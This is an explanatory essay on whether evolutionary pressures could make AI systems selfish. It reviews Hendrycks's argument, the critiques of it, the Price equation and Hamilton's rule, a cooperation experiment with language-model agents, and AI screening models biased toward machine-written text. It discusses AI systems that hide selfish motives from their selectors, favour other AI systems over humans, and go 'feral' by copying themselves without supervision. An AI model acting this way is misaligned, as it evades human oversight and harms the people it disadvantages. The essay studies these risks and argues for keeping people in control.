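AI systems might come to favour one another over many generations even if today's models don't. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will shape AI systems much as natural selection shapes animals, and that the most influential systems will end up selfish.

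Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that perform well.

Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. He argues that the less constrained agent will tend to earn more because it has more options, and that other companies will copy it. He expects human intentions to matter less and less as oversight weakens and AI systems help to design their successors. The argument combines claims about which traits spread, whom AI systems would favour, and whether they would turn on people, and each claim needs its own evidence.

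Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that selection doesn't depend on biology. In its simplest form, which assumes exact copying, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Here z is how much of a trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The left side is the change in the trait's average over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

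Suppose half of all agents will break a rule when doing so benefits them. If companies make 1.2 copies of each rule-breaker for every copy they make of each other agent, the rule-breakers' share rises to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. If companies make only 0.8 copies, it falls to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The equation is correct in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one describes the real market.

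Boudry and Friederich base their objection on this gap. Dogs also meet the three conditions for natural selection, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people controlled which dogs reproduced and often killed the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI and then drawing conclusions that hold only for the blind kind found in the wild.

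They argue that the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, not on a general tendency towards selfishness. They don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal.

However, a breeder can select only for traits that are visible. A system that understood how people were selecting it might behave well for as long as that was useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to a purely evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring in practice. Selfish motives could arise in another way, such as through instrumental convergence, and deception could then keep people from selecting against them. Their paper explicitly sets instrumental convergence aside.

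Hendrycks also stresses how quickly AI systems could evolve, with generations that might last minutes instead of decades. Shorter generations would make traits spread or disappear sooner, but they wouldn't determine which traits spread. If a trait has a 1% advantage in each generation, its odds are multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, over 500 generations, so it could go from one system in a hundred to more than half the population. A 1% disadvantage would remove it about as fast.

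Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One example is a system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI systems. By this definition, a very useful product can be selfish without having any motive. This makes it quite plausible that selfish traits will spread, but it doesn't imply that the systems will be hostile.

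Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments instead of the formal model that evolutionary biologists and economists would build. This is a serious weakness because the direction of the effect depends on quantities the argument leaves unspecified, such as how often customers and regulators notice misconduct and how much getting caught costs the company.

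Experimental evidence about selection among language models is limited. In a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), described by Hammond and colleagues, agents played a game in which cooperation helped the group but left the individual worse off, and later generations inherited the strategies of successful agents. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and then declined, while Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

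So selection did not make every population selfish, at least over the few generations in this game. The three models also behaved differently, which is evidence against the idea that similar training gives different developers' models the same dispositions. But the models are now old, each group contained only one kind of model, and no people took part, so the study can't show how selection would affect the way AI systems treat humans.

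Loyalty to other AI systems is a further step. Biologists explain much of animals' loyalty to relatives with Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours helping another individual when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness here means how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same trait. If helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 3, selection favours it when r is above one third.

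Two exact copies of a model have a relatedness, r, of 1, so they could easily evolve to help one another. Two models from different makers might be no more related than average, in which case Hamilton's rule predicts that they would be no more likely to help each other than to help people. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will be far more closely related to one another than to humans, who he says are closer to cows than to AI. If AI systems and people compete in one population, AI systems from different makers might count as distant relatives. But nobody has measured this relatedness, and the family effects found in models that judge text suggest that models would be loyal only to others from the same maker.

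Hostility to people needs a further explanation, because a lack of kinship only removes a reason to help them. Hendrycks offers two explanations. He argues that AI systems will stop returning favours once people have nothing to offer, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. He also expects AI-only groups to outcompete mixed groups, and compares the AI-only groups to chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and are vicious towards outsiders.

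The comparison with ravens predicts neglect more than hostility, though neglect could still be disastrous. Bayesian Investor points out that a large enough population of AI systems could, without any ill will, produce so much waste heat that it severely restricted life on Earth. The comparison with chimpanzees predicts hostility, but only if AI systems treat other AI systems as their troop. Hendrycks simply expects that they will be "more likely to see one another as part of their group", but the experiments with labels give this little support.

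His own account also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would act as one class. In a passage on why evolution would be bad for AI systems too, he warns that it could leave them "locked in perpetual conflict". Chimpanzee troops fight one another, and AI systems that evolved in the same way might form many hostile groups instead. People could suffer badly in such conflicts even if the AI systems were not united against them.

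Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. Evolution could well produce dangerous and selfish systems under those conditions. Even then, systems intelligent enough to plan their own development might choose their successors deliberately, so blind selection would not necessarily take over. The practical lesson is to keep people in control of which systems get copied.

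### Harm without coordination

People could lose out to AI systems that have no common plan, no loyalty and no contact with one another. If many companies use models to choose between sellers or applicants, and those models share a preference for machine-written text, their separate choices will all disadvantage people who write for themselves.

Laurito and colleagues call the first likely result a "gate tax", the price people must pay to use a leading model to get past the models that screen them. They expect it to widen the divide between people who have the money and skills to use such models and people who don't. If the screening models are partly reacting to signs of a writer's class or nationality, the penalty may fall hardest on people who can least afford a leading model.

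Paying the tax is also wasteful. Suppose two lamp sellers compete for 100 sales a month, each worth £2 in profit, and a machine-written listing beats a human-written one by 60 sales to 40 purely because of bias. The seller with the human-written listing can gain ten sales a month by paying for a model, so it makes sense to pay up to £20 a month. Once both sellers pay, they get 50 sales each, the same as if neither had paid.

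Small advantages grow when people must win several times in a row. Suppose 1,000 people with machine-written applications and 1,000 without go through three rounds of selection, and each round passes 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the rounds are independent, 216 people from the first group get through and 64 from the second. The odds are

1.5³ = 3.375,

or about 3.4 to 1, although no single round favoured the first group by more than 1.5 to 1.

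The rounds may not be independent, because the same model might do the screening each time. If it always passes the same people, 600 and 400 get through, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. But shared judgement is worse for people who apply to several employers and need only one offer. With three independent employers, a person with a 40% chance at each has a 78% chance of at least one offer. If all three use a model that makes the same decision, the chance stays at 40%, because anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all three.

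Markets might correct some of this. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who showed that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time, because they pass over good workers and lose money to employers who don't. Later models that allow for imperfect markets found that bias can persist. Becker's mechanism also works only when bias costs the biased party money. If a buyer's model chooses between two listings for identical lamps, the seller it passes over loses a sale, but the buyer gets the same lamp either way and has no reason to replace the model.

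Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own account and only they and a few companies have access to the best models. Agents that prefer machine-written offers might then deal mostly with one another, and human workers and sellers would gradually lose their place in the economy. Laurito and colleagues accept that this could happen even if the agents had no such bias.

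AI systems could also come to deal mainly with each other because it is faster and more convenient. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to enliven the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human participants. They expect AI systems to deal with other AI systems partly because these are quicker, cheaper and more compatible. Bayesian Investor wonders whether AI systems will enforce contracts so strictly that they avoid anyone who once missed a deadline by five seconds. To measure how much of the shift was due to bias, researchers would have to test how often AI systems choose AI suppliers over human ones with the same prices, speed and reliability.

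Early losses can also create real disadvantages. A seller who loses sales gets fewer customer reviews and has less money to improve the product, and a worker who misses out on jobs gains less experience. An unbiased selector might then choose the AI supplier for its better record, so correcting the original bias would no longer be enough to restore the person's chances.
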